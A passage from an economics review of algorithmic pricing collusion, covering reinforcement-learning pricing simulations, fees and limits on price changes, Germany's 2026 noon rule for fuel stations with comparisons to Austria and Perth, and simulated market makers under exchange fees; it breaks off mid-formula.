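Calvano and colleagues had anticipated some of this. In their main version, both programs were playing their best response in about half of the sessions, and failing to do so lost the programs only 0.2% of their profit on average. After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before recovering, and the researchers thought a purely mechanical return to the old price would not explain this. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), they later distinguished genuine collusion from "spurious" high prices. They classed their 2020 results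 as genuine because the programs retaliated and because prices depended on the programs' patience.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and reproduced the retaliation. But when they forced a program to raise its price, its rival usually responded with the same kind of price cut. In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point. Calvano and colleagues had seen prices recover in 92% of their sessions and taken this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the recovery is uninformative, because prices would recover after any disturbance. Even programs with random numbers for estimates returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time.

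Their most damaging result is that a program could have earned 17.5% more on average by cheating, if it had planned its whole sequence of prices against its rival's fixed strategy, although a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found such a plan. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, the available gain was still 10.4%.

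That is hard to reconcile with the 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues report. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation covered only single departures from the learned strategy. They may be right, although five pairs are a small sample. The retaliation is well established, but it probably would not protect the high price against a rival that plans ahead.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper on Q-learning firms, shows that a pair of strategies with no punishment can sustain high prices.

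### Faster learners and changing demand

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic, a more capable learning method that applies what it learns about one price to nearby prices and experiments more where it is less certain. The programs settled in about 50,000 rounds, compared with about a million for Q-learning. Their profit gain was lower than Q-learning's, averaging about 30% and ranging from 10% to 60% in individual runs.

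In 36% of Frick's tests, retaliation made a one-round price cut unprofitable. This is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems, because the share was 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. In most of the other tests, the program that cut its price gained very little. Frick also mentions that a different method, proximal policy optimization, reached a profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever its rival did. More advanced programs can thus reach high prices sooner, with or without punishment.

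Changing demand might also make collusion harder. When Calvano and colleagues added demand shocks that their programs could not observe in advance, the profit gain fell from 85% to between 70% and 80%. The effect seems to depend on the market. *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that demand shocks substantially reduced performance under logit demand, made little difference in a model where buyers choose the nearer seller, and raised profits when demand was linear.

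In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) gave Q-learning programs information about demand before they set prices. Patient programs charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak, so they would rarely have paid a price-change cost, even in an unstable market.

### What a fee could correct

If retaliation is what keeps prices high, a fee on price changes alters the profit from cheating. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, each program earns 0.338 a round when both charge the high price. A program that undercuts earns 0.368 in that round and 0.223 in the next, when both charge the low price. Both then return to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cheater gains about 0.03 and then loses about 0.11, for a net loss of about 0.08. If each price change costs 0.01, the cheater pays once to cut its price and again to raise it, so its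 net loss grows to about 0.10. As in the headphone example, the fee discourages the price cut that buyers want.

A program that has failed to learn may charge a high price because it has rarely tried a lower one in that situation. Its estimate for the lower price is wrong, and a fee on price changes does not correct it. Once the program has stopped experimenting and keeps its price constant, it never pays the fee and has no reason to change its behaviour.

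A fee could have more effect while the program is still learning. A program that picks one of 15 prices at random changes its price 14 times out of 15, so it would pay the fee on almost every experiment. It would probably learn to keep its current price, but it is hard to predict whether that price would be high or low. Klein's programs would have difficulty learning even this, because they don't take into account their own last price, which determines whether a choice incurs the fee.

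A simulation could settle much of this, and training a pair of Calvano and colleagues' programs takes a few seconds of computing time. Researchers would subtract the fee from each program's profit during training and then repeat the forced price cut, preferably along with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's search for the best way to cheat.

### When the programs change their prices

The closest existing work is *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026), which simulates two Q-learning programs that change their prices at random moments. When one program changes its price, the other changes its own at the same moment with some probability. The study varies this probability from 0 to 1 and also varies what the programs can see.

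| What the program sees | Prices always change together | Prices change independently |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rival | High prices, if it experiments little | Close to competitive |
| The rival's average price since its own last change | High prices and retaliation | Little sign of either |
| The rival's current price | High prices and retaliation | High prices and retaliation |

The first row shows how programs can reach high prices without watching each other. When both charge a low price, both earn little, and their estimates of what that price earns fall together. They then switch to the high price at about the same time, and each earns more. If they change prices at different times, the first to switch loses its customers to the other and soon abandons the high price.

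These results help explain why Klein's programs, which saw each other's current prices, could collude while taking turns. Conjeaud and colleagues found that independent timing does little to prevent collusion among programs with that information. They suggest that platforms should give sellers only averages of their competitors' prices over time. This would be difficult for shops that post their prices on the open web. The results for programs that see their rivals' prices come from only ten runs per setting.

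Conjeaud and colleagues did not test slower price changes. Each program made about a million changes, regardless of how closely the two were synchronized. Slowing both programs equally would not change the outcome of such a simulation, because a Q-learning program discounts future profits at a fixed rate per round, however long a round lasts.

Changing prices less often would make a large difference to how long the learning takes in a real market. The table uses Calvano and colleagues' average of 850,000 rounds for a moderate amount of experimentation, and Frick's figure of 50,000.

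| Time between price changes | Q-learning, 850,000 rounds | Soft actor-critic, 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 295 days | 17 days |
| One hour | 97 years | 6 years |
| One day | 2,300 years | 137 years |

The best argument for limiting how often prices can change is probably that it slows learning. If programs have to learn to collude by trial and error in the market itself, a limit of one change a day could make learning take longer than any shop stays in business. But prices start to rise well before learning is complete, and the faster method that Frick mentions would need only about 14 years of daily prices.

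Sellers can also train their programs in advance. To test how much this would help, Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's re-matched programs, which did no further learning, lost 80% of their price increase. Advance training would therefore give two independent shops only a modest head start. If both shops bought programs that one supplier had trained together, they could charge high prices from the first day, and a frequency limit would not delay them.

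### A fast shop and a slow shop

Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than another. Brown and MacKay, whose work Klein summarizes, showed this in a model where firms use programs to respond to their rivals' prices. The firms choose to update at different speeds because the slower one then leads on price, the faster one follows, and both earn more. Brown and MacKay also examined data from online retailers and found pricing patterns consistent with the model.

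Suppose each headphone shop sells $120 - 3p + 2r$ pairs a day, where $p$ is its own margin over cost in dollars and $r$ is its rival's. If they set prices simultaneously, each charges a margin of $30 and earns $2,700 a day. Suppose instead that one shop sets its price in the morning and the other can respond within seconds. The fast shop's best response is a margin of $20 + r/3$, so the slow shop knows that if it raises its margin, the fast one will raise its own by a third as much.

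| | Slow shop | Fast shop | Both, if they colluded fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | $34.29 | $31.43 | $60 |
| Daily profit | $2,743 | $2,963 | $3,600 |

Both shops charge more than before, but neither threatens the other. The fast shop chooses its most profitable price each time, so a regulator looking for signs that one shop punishes the other would find none.

An equal limit on how often the shops can change prices could remove this advantage and the price increase it causes, even in a market without a cartel. But the shops would also have to change their prices at the same moment. If both changed prices once a day, one in the morning and one in the evening, each could still respond to the other's posted price, as in Klein's simulations. Simultaneous changes also have a drawback, because Conjeaud and colleagues' programs reached high prices most easily in that setting. Nobody has compared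 the two effects in the same market.

A charge per price change is a poor substitute for an equal limit on how often shops can change prices, because it lets each shop choose its own speed. The slow shop might give up frequent changes while the fast one kept paying for them, which would preserve the difference in speed.

*Pricing with algorithms* (2022), another theoretical paper, argues that programs also lead to outright collusion when they respond quickly and their owners commit to them for some time. A limit that slowed the responses might weaken the collusion too, but the paper does not test one.

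### Sending buyers to the cheaper seller

An online marketplace can reward price cuts instead of charging for price changes. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) simulated a platform that steers buyers by deciding which sellers to display prominently. The platform gave a Q-learning seller a prominent position for longer if it appeared to undercut a collusive price. This made the market more competitive, and in their model both the platform and its customers gained.

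The patience threshold suggests why the platform should keep favouring a shop that cuts its price for more than one round. In the first headphone example, a shop earned 6 a round by colluding, 10 when it undercut and 2 under competition. At a patience of 0.95, colluding is worth 120 in total and undercutting 48, so a single round of extra sales would have to bring in another 72 to make undercutting worthwhile. If the platform kept favouring the shop, the shop would need to earn about 5.8 in each later round. That is nearly as much as it earned by colluding, so the platform would have to send it a large share of the buyers.

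Unlike a price-change cost, steering makes undercutting more profitable. It could also help programs that have failed to learn. A program that tries a lower price and gains many customers will raise its estimate of that price's profit, whether it had kept its old price to avoid retaliation or by mistake. This works only while the program is still experimenting, or if its owner changes the price.

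Steering requires a platform that controls what buyers see, so it would not work for two shops with their own websites. Sellers can also adapt to it. Using data from Amazon's Buy Box, which selects one seller's offer to show first, Musolff (2022) found that repricing programs avoided competition by regularly raising their prices. A platform that rewards whichever seller is cheapest at the moment may therefore get frequent undercutting without a low average price.

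## Limits on price increases at fuel stations

Software sets many of the prices at German fuel stations. Since 1 April 2026, the stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The law applies whether a person or a program sets the price. The researchers who have evaluated it measured stations' margins and how often prices changed. They did not measure collusion, although an earlier study of the same market came close to measuring it.

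### Pricing software and German margins

Since 2013, German stations have had to report their price changes almost immediately to a transparency unit at the Bundeskartellamt, the national cartel office. This gives researchers a nearly complete record of who changed which price and when. Six companies account for 84% of sales.

Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, examined its effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges and what the fuel costs. They did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these changes happened at about the same time.

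Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, their business may already have been improving. To account for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. Brand headquarters usually decides whether to adopt, and that decision has little to do with conditions at any one station.

Among stations that adopted the software, margins rose only at those with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it. In a 2020 working-paper version, the estimated increase was about 9% on average and about 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. In those markets, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had the software.

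The results suggest that the software weakened competition, since better demand forecasting alone should have raised margins at isolated stations too. The year's delay would be expected if the programs had to learn to keep prices high. The evidence of collusion is still indirect, because Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted the software, and a rise in margins alone does not show whether the programs punished undercutting.

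### A price that can only fall until noon

By early 2026, German stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day. Seven or eight times a day, prices jumped and then fell as stations gradually undercut one another. These Edgeworth cycles also appeared in Klein's simulations. Fuel prices rose sharply after the Iran war began on 28 February, and the government proposed the noon rule within weeks. The bill, which the Bundestag published in March, was meant to limit how often stations raise prices. The law allows a fine of up to €100,000 for an increase at any time other than noon.

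The rule makes a price cut harder to reverse, though it does not charge stations for cutting. Suppose two stations on the same road each sell 250 litres an hour at a margin of 16 cents, so each earns €40 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent and sells 375 litres an hour until the other matches it ten minutes later. It earns an extra €2.71 in those ten minutes. After that, both stations sell 250 litres an hour at a margin of 15 cents, and each earns €2.50 an hour less than before.

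If both stations can return to the old price an hour after the rival matches the cut, the station that cut first gains about 20 cents. Under the noon rule, a cut at 12:30 p.m. lasts until noon the next day, and that station loses about €56. Cutting is profitable only between about 10:45 a.m. and noon. The example exaggerates the effect, because a station that expects its rival to cut anyway has little reason to wait, and real stations do lower their prices through the afternoon and evening. The rule still makes an early cut more expensive for the station that starts it, much as a price-change cost would.

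The rule also makes it safer to raise prices. A station that raises its price too far at noon can see its rivals' prices and come down a minute later, but one that raises it too little has to wait 24 hours to correct the mistake, so each station has good reason to start high. The law also sets the same time for every station's increases, so no station has to go first and lose its customers until a rival follows, as happens in Klein's simulations.

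A predictable pattern could also help drivers, who can learn when fuel is cheap and buy it then. If enough of them do, stations have to compete harder for customers in those hours. The overall effect is therefore uncertain in theory, although there is little reason to expect lower prices. In a model published as the rule took effect, Denter (2026) found that limiting stations to one price increase a day leaves the expected average price unchanged or raises it.

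### Six cents a litre

The first evaluation, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026), came from the research institute ZEW in Mannheim and the University of Düsseldorf. It used prices from about 15,000 stations between 18 March and 15 April, roughly 14 days on either side of the change.

A station's margin here is the pump price minus taxes, fees and the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp area. If petrol costs €2.10 a litre at the pump, about 176.5 cents remain after value-added tax, and 96.5 cents after the energy tax, the carbon tax and a small fee for emergency stocks. With a wholesale price of 80 cents, the margin would be 16.5 cents. This has to cover transport, storage and running the station, as well as profit.

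They then looked for a break in the margins on 1 April, with an equation of this form:

$$m_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{Post}_t + \beta_2\,\text{Trend}_t + \beta_3\,(\text{Post}_t \times \text{Trend}_t) + \text{controls}$$

Here $m_{it}$ is the margin of station $i$ on day $t$, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for stations that are always more expensive or cheaper than others. $\text{Post}_t$ is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards, so $\beta_1$ is the jump in margins when the rule began. $\beta_2$ is the daily trend before the rule, and $\beta_3$ is the change in that trend afterwards. The controls account for weekdays, public holidays and school holidays.

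Petrol margins rose by between 5.7 and 6.4 cents a litre, depending on the controls. With all controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 8 cents. A 6-cent increase is about 7 cents at the pump with value-added tax, or roughly €3.60 on a 50-litre tank.

For diesel, the corresponding estimate is 2.3 cents, with an interval from about −3 to 7, which is compatible with no effect but also with an increase as large as the one for petrol. Diesel margins had swung widely even before the rule, at times by as much as 15 cents from their level on the day before it began. Jung and colleagues suggest that diesel drivers react more strongly to prices, and that stations hesitated to approach €2.50 a litre because they worried about losing demand and about further regulation. These explanations may be right, but the data are too noisy to show that diesel behaved differently.

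The table adds the estimated difference for each group to that of its reference group, using the versions with all controls.

| Stations | Rise in petrol margin (cents a litre) | Rise in diesel margin (cents a litre) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Brands with fewer than 50 stations | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Brands with 50 to 399 stations | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Brands with 400 or more stations | 5.9 | 2.5 |
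| West | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| North | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| East | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| South | 6.4 | 3.9 |

Small brands and independent stations raised their petrol margins most, but only by 0.8 cents more than the largest chains. Jung and colleagues overstate this difference when they describe the increase as concentrated among small stations, because the large chains' margins also rose, by almost 6 cents. In ZEW's press release, *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, co-author Justus Haucap suggests that large companies held back because they are more likely to attract the cartel office's attention. Another possible reason is that independents used to do more of the undercutting, so they had more to lose from a rule that makes price cuts harder to reverse. The study does not test either explanation.

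The regional differences are also modest. Jung and colleagues say in their introduction that the effect was weaker or absent in eastern Germany, but they estimate a larger petrol increase there than in the west. They link the larger increase in the south to higher incomes and to differences in how crude oil reaches the region.

### Cheaper hours and dearer hours

The rule replaced the seven or eight daily price cycles with one. Prices now peak between noon and 4 p.m. and are lowest from about 7 a.m. until noon. Drivers who can choose when to refuel no longer have to check an app several times a day, but someone who needs fuel at 1 p.m. on a long journey now pays more for bad timing.

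Jung and colleagues also estimated how the increase in margins varied over the day. For petrol, the increase was about 5 cents smaller at 7 a.m. than at midnight, about the same as at midnight by 11 a.m., and about 4 cents larger at noon. It grew during the morning even though stations cannot raise prices then, probably because prices used to peak at around 7 a.m. and then fall, so abolishing that peak made the most difference at that hour.

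Despite these figures, margins probably rose even in the morning. The deviations roughly cancel out over the day, so the increase at midnight was probably close to the average of 6 cents. The margin at 7 a.m. would then have been about a cent higher than at the same hour in March.

Drivers who changed when they refuelled may still have saved money. The study has data on prices but not on sales, so its average gives quiet and busy hours equal weight. If many drivers switched from refuelling in the afternoon to the late morning, the average margin per litre sold rose by less than 6 cents.

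### Was it the rule, and was it collusion?

The study is less conclusive than its number of stations suggests, because all of them came under the rule on the same day. It compares one fortnight with another and has no group of unaffected stations, so anything else that changed in early April could have contributed to the result. Wholesale prices were turbulent because of the war, and Easter fell on the first weekend after the rule began. Jung and colleagues controlled for the holidays, but a single Easter provides little data for estimating their effect.

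Petrol prices may also have still been adjusting to the war, so some of the increase in petrol margins might have come without the rule. Jacob Schildknecht, one of the study's authors, says in the press release that diesel prices had risen sharply since the start of the war, whereas petrol prices were slower to adjust. But petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their late-March level for the two weeks before the rule, then jumped as soon as it took effect. A delayed reaction to the war would have had to start on almost exactly the same day, so the rule probably caused at least part of the jump.

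It is less clear how long the increase lasted. It peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. The estimated daily trend was also 0.1 to 0.2 cents lower after 1 April than before. If that had continued, the increase would have disappeared within five to eight weeks, but the change in trend is not statistically significant.

In a parliamentary answer published by the Bundestag, the German government described a shorter effect. It said the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April and then dropped sharply to roughly its late-March level. This is closer to the study's erratic results for diesel than to its results for petrol. The two accounts may also rely on different wholesale prices. Jung and colleagues used prices from Dutch and Belgian ports, so if German wholesalers raised theirs by more, the study would count the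 difference as extra retail margin even though the stations did not earn it.

Even if the rule raised margins, stations may not have colluded. A station that cannot raise its price before tomorrow noon risks selling at a loss if wholesale prices jump this evening. Even an owner with no interest in cooperating with rivals would protect against this by starting high and waiting to see what happens to costs before lowering the price. This precaution should raise margins most when costs are volatile. It should also have affected diesel more than petrol, which the estimates neither confirm nor rule out.

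A better test would use the transparency unit's records to repeat Assad and colleagues' comparison between stations with and without local rivals. If margins rose just as much at isolated stations, weaker competition can't be the main reason, and caution about costs becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers could also check whether neighbours respond to an afternoon cut with a larger one, and whether the station that cut first faces lower prices the next day. Jung and colleagues compared brands and regions, but neither comparison shows how many rivals a station has nearby or whether it uses pricing software.

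### What Germany has learned since April

According to later reports, prices now change less often. In June, *12-Uhr-Regel*, in the trade magazine Autohaus, reported that the government's first evaluation counted only six or seven price changes a day, down from more than 20 before the rule. At most one of these can be an increase, so nearly all must be cuts. The evaluation found that prices were steadier over the day but probably no lower. The Bundeskartellamt's quarterly report in July, summarized in *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), also attributed a marked drop in price fluctuations to the rule.

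ADAC, Germany's largest motorists' club, drew the opposite conclusion and called for an end to the rule in September. Rhein-Zeitung's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) quotes its complaint that price swings over the day had become larger. Both descriptions can be true, because stations now make one big increase a day instead of seven or eight smaller ones. A regulator who counted only price changes would regard the rule as a success, but that count does not measure how much drivers pay.

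Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* reports that about two thirds of respondents to a survey by the independent stations' trade association also favoured abolishing the rule completely, and that many companies had trouble applying it. This is surprising if independents gained the most from higher margins. They may have lost customers, or paid more for their fuel, in which case the measured increase went to the wholesalers. They may also dislike having to change all their prices at noon. A trade association's survey is weak evidence about profits, but it is a reason to be cautious about concluding from the study that small stations enjoyed a windfall.

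The rule's effect has become harder to isolate because the government cut fuel taxes for two months, until the end of June. Their return on 1 July added 17 cents a litre (en2x, 2026, *Ende des „Tankrabatts“*). The oil-industry association insists that its members passed the whole tax cut on to drivers, but the Bundeskartellamt found that stations passed on most of it, not all. Even a few cents' disagreement over how much was passed on is as large as the effect researchers are trying to measure.

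In September, the question of abolishing the rule reached the Bundesrat, which represents the German states. By then, the hoped-for drop in prices had not come, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). The rule was still in force on 2 December, when the federal cabinet approved a second measure, a cap on fuel prices from January 2027. The Bundestag still has to pass the cap.

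Under the cap, as the energy analyst Steffen Bukold (2026) describes it in *Kabinettsbeschluss*, the transparency unit would calculate a maximum price for each fuel every working day, which would apply from noon the next day. The maximum would be a seven-day average of German wholesale prices plus a fixed margin and value-added tax. The margin is 15.3 cents for standard petrol and 16.1 cents for diesel. The 6-cent increase that Jung and colleagues found equals about two fifths of the permitted petrol margin, though they measured margins from a different wholesale price.

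A cap would directly limit the size of the noon increase, which the noon rule leaves to the stations. But Bukold expects the industry to respond by lowering prices more slowly after noon, and thinks the cap would reduce prices by only a few cents on most days when it applies. Economists quoted in *Spritpreisdeckel verabschiedet* (Koch, 2026) also doubt that it will help much. An official maximum could even make coordination easier, because every station would know in advance the highest price its rivals can charge and could raise its own price to that level at noon.

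The law that created the noon rule requires an evaluation after one year. The cap is due to run at least until the end of March 2027, and another 17-cent tax rebate expires around the turn of the year. The official evaluation will therefore cover a less stable market than Jung and colleagues studied, unless it concentrates on 2026.

### Austria's longer record

Germany modelled its rule closely on one that Austria introduced in 2011, which also allows only one increase a day, at noon. *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act* (Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert, 2021) compares Austrian prices with those of a weighted mix of other countries, chosen to resemble Austria before the rule. This provides the comparison group that the German study lacks. The paper finds no clear effect on average prices, and Jung and colleagues describe the Austrian evidence as a whole as inconclusive.

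The Austrian result is a reason to doubt that Germany's 6 cents will last, but the two rules differ. Austria publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, whereas Germany publishes every price. Austrian stations therefore have to be cheap to be listed, which rewards price cuts much as the simulated marketplace of Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest did by giving prominent positions to sellers that undercut. If that reward offset a tendency for the noon rule to raise prices, the combined effect in Austria could be close to zero while the German rule kept prices higher. No study has separated the effect of the noon rule from that of the selective listings.

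Obradovits (2014), in *Austrian-style gasoline price regulation*, showed how such a rule can hurt drivers without increasing stations' profits. In his model, two stations sell in two periods, and drivers can buy at once or come back later. When stations may not raise their prices in the second period, they charge more in the first and less in the second, and their total expected profit stays the same. Some drivers then wait for the lower price. A driver who saves 4 cents a litre on 50 litres gains €2, so waiting is sensible even if returning later takes €1.50 worth of time and trouble. Nobody gains that €1.50, and since the stations earn as much as before, drivers as a group are worse off by the value of the time and trouble they spend on waiting.

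This could explain part of the German result without any collusion. Average posted margins can rise while stations earn no more per litre, if enough drivers move to the cheap hours. Data on when Germans buy fuel would show how much of the result this explains.

### How stations in Perth learned to coordinate

Western Australia has a much stricter rule. Since 2001, stations have had to tell the government each afternoon what they will charge the next day. The government publishes these prices, which take effect at 6 a.m. and cannot be raised or cut for 24 hours. If a station undercuts its rivals, they cannot match its price until the next morning, which rules out the fast retaliation that is the main worry about pricing software.

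Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, followed every station's prices in Perth for 15 years. From about 2009, BP, which had the largest network, used its own prices to show rivals a simple pattern in which prices jumped every Thursday and then fell by about 2 cents a litre a day until the next jump. BP sometimes tested a change at a few stations first. Over about three years the other large chains joined in, and margins rose.

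The stations did not need to talk, because each knew from the pattern when to raise prices and how fast to lower them, and could see from the government's published prices who had kept to it. A station that cut by 5 cents instead of 2 would have stood out the next day. Byrne and de Roos treat this as tacit collusion, and their evidence for it is stronger than any yet available on the German rule, because they could follow how firms proposed, tested and adopted the pattern.

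The rule is not to blame for all of this. It had been in force for about eight years before the new pattern emerged, and fuel prices move in cycles in many cities without such a rule. But the Perth stations learned to coordinate with only one price change a day, so a daily limit does not always prevent collusion. The limit may even have made coordination easier, because each day every firm could see all its rivals' prices at the same time.

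German law already sets noon as the time for price increases, which gives stations an advantage that those in Perth lacked. BP and its rivals there needed years to settle on Thursday. German stations still have to work out how far to raise prices and how fast to lower them, and those with pricing software can try a new pattern every day. If they take as long to settle on a pattern as the stations in Perth did, an evaluation after one year will be too early to detect it.

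## Simulated trading algorithms under exchange fees and coarse price steps

Share dealers have also coordinated through a pattern in their prices, much as the Perth fuel stations did. In the early 1990s, prices on Nasdaq usually moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that market makers avoided odd eighths in 70 of 100 actively traded shares. A dealer who quotes only in quarters cannot offer a spread below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes therefore lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of an eighth.

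According to *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2021), newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994, and on the 27th several dealers suddenly began using odd eighths more often. In December 1997 brokerage firms agreed to pay about $900 million to end a civil suit, without admitting wrongdoing. Some dealers had apparently harassed colleagues who narrowed the spread, so there is evidence of punishment as well as of high prices. Dealers can also follow a rule such as "quote only in quarters" without exchanging any messages. American regulators responded with new rules on handling orders, and the market later switched to one-cent price steps.

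Several researchers have since simulated trading programs to see whether they reach similar outcomes by themselves. The simulations below measured spreads, trading profits or selling costs, and only some tested whether the programs punish a rival. One directly tests whether an exchange's fees can stop programs from keeping spreads wide.

### Two market makers and a rebate

Most American exchanges pay market makers a rebate on each trade, funded by a fee on takers, the investors who accept the makers' prices. A few charge makers and pay takers. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) capped the taker fee at 0.3 cents a share. In 2018 it proposed an experiment with different fees, but the exchanges sued and had it stopped in 2020, so researchers have to rely on simulations.

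In *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (Han, 2022), two Q-learning programs make a market in one share. In every round, each program chooses how far from the midpoint to set its buying and selling prices, from one to four ticks on each side. It puts most of its orders at the chosen distance and a few at the others. Wider quotes attract fewer investors. Each program receives a summary of all the quotes that doesn't identify which are the rival's.

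Without fees, both programs settled on two ticks. Each earned 34.2 a round, compared with 26.5 if both had chosen one tick. This is not evidence of collusion, because two ticks is the best choice for a maker that cares only about the current round. A program that cut its quotes to one tick while its rival stayed at two would have earned less than 34.2.

A rebate changes this because it is a fixed amount per share. At 0.2 ticks, it adds 10% to what a maker earns on a share at two ticks and 20% at one tick, so it favours the narrower quote. The taker fee has a similar effect because, in this model, it drives away more investors when quotes are already wide.

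| Discount factor | Rebate | Average distance from the midpoint | Makers receive | Investors pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.69 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.52 | 1.57 |

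All amounts are in ticks per share. Han measures transaction costs as the amount that makers receive. The last column adds the 0.05 that the exchange keeps whenever there is a fee.

At a discount factor of 0.95, a rebate of 0.2 brought the makers' quotes down to one tick and cut the investors' cost by a third. A larger rebate raised the cost again, because the quotes were already at their lowest level. At 0.99, rebates of 0.1 and 0.2 made investors worse off, since they paid the fee and still faced wide quotes. Only a rebate of 0.5 narrowed the quotes, and it required a fee of 0.55 ticks, which would exceed the SEC's 2005 cap if a tick is one cent. Han concludes that regulators may need a minimum rebate as well as a maximum fee.

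### Collusion or a failure to notice

With a rebate of 0.1, the makers do have a reason to undercut each other. A maker that undercuts earns 32.0 a round. Han's averages for prices and orders imply that each earns about 29.2 if both stay at two ticks and 27.5 if both move to one. If undercutting led to permanent competition, the patience threshold would be

$$\frac{32.0-29.2}{32.0-27.5} \approx 0.6$$

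The programs behaved roughly as predicted. At discount factors of 0 and 0.5 they quoted one tick, and at 0.95 they stayed at two ticks in 80% of the runs. Collusion would explain this pattern. But Han never forced a program to undercut to see whether its rival retaliated, so he calls the outcome "cooperation".

The result at a discount factor of 0.99 and a rebate of 0.2 looks more like a mistake. By the same calculation, each maker earned about 27 a round at two ticks, but would have earned about 28 if both had moved to one tick, and 34.4 if it had undercut alone. The fee had removed both the individual and the joint incentive to keep quotes wide, but the programs kept them wide anyway.

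One possible reason is that very patient programs have trouble detecting small gains. At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady profit of 27 a round is worth about 2,700, so an extra 7 from undercutting changes the estimate by less than 0.3%. At 0.95, the same profit is worth 540 and the gain is about 1.4%. If this is right, a fee has to change which price is most profitable and make the difference large enough for the program to detect while it is still experimenting.

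Han attributes the wide quotes at 0.99 to the makers' far-sightedness and says that a rebate of 0.1 can increase such makers' profits. With the rebate, they received more per share, but each handled about 7.5 orders a round on each side of the market instead of 9.0, so their total revenue fell by roughly 14%.

### Charging the makers instead

Han also tried the reverse scheme, in which makers pay a fee and the exchange passes most of it on to the investors. Of the schemes simulated, this one is closest to a trade fee on the suspected colluders. At the highest level tested, makers paid 0.75 ticks a share and investors received 0.70.

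The makers kept quoting about two ticks, so investors gained only from the payment, which lowered their cost to 1.30 ticks from 1.89 without any fee. The lower cost attracted more trading, raising each maker's orders from 9.0 to 15.7 a round on each side. Each maker's revenue after the fee was about 15% higher than before.

The result would be worse if a government kept the money, as with a transaction tax. After a fee of 0.75, a maker earns 1.25 per share at two ticks and 0.25 at one tick. The two-tick quote therefore earns five times as much per share as the one-tick quote, compared with twice as much without the fee. Undercutting would be worthwhile only if the lower price brought in far more trades. Han did not simulate this case, but these figures suggest that a trade fee can discourage undercutting when prices move in coarse steps.

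Even the rebate that worked would need constant adjustment. With a rebate of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.95, raising volatility from 0.4 to 0.6 returned the makers to two ticks, because investors in a volatile market trade even at poor prices. Makers more averse to holding unsold shares also went back to wide quotes. A regulator would therefore have to raise the fee when volatility rose, and Han notes that the required fee could then cost investors about as much as the wide spread.

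Adding market makers lowered investors' costs more than any fee did. Without fees, the average cost was 1.88 ticks with four makers, 1.06 with six and 1.00 with eight. The lowest cost with a rebate was 1.26 ticks, higher than with six makers, because investors also have to finance the rebate. Six makers may not be enough in other settings, since Han proved in the 2021 paper that, for programs without memory, wide spreads can survive even as the number of makers grows without limit.

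### Why the size of the step matters

In Han's market, wide spreads persist partly because a maker can only undercut by a whole tick. The 2021 paper has a simpler example. Two makers can each quote 0.8 or 0.1 from the midpoint. The lower quote gets the whole trade, and equal quotes share it. If both quote 0.8, each earns 0.4. A maker that undercuts must quote 0.1 and earns only 0.1, so neither does. If the lower option is 0.41 instead, undercutting earns 0.41 and becomes just worthwhile.

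Cartea, Chang and Penalva, in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, worked out how the tick size affects which prices can last. In their model, makers offer to sell at a distance $a$ above the midpoint, up to a maximum of 2. The cheapest offer is the most likely to trade, but a dearer one sometimes gets there first because orders reach the exchange with random delays. With two makers, the expected profit of the first is

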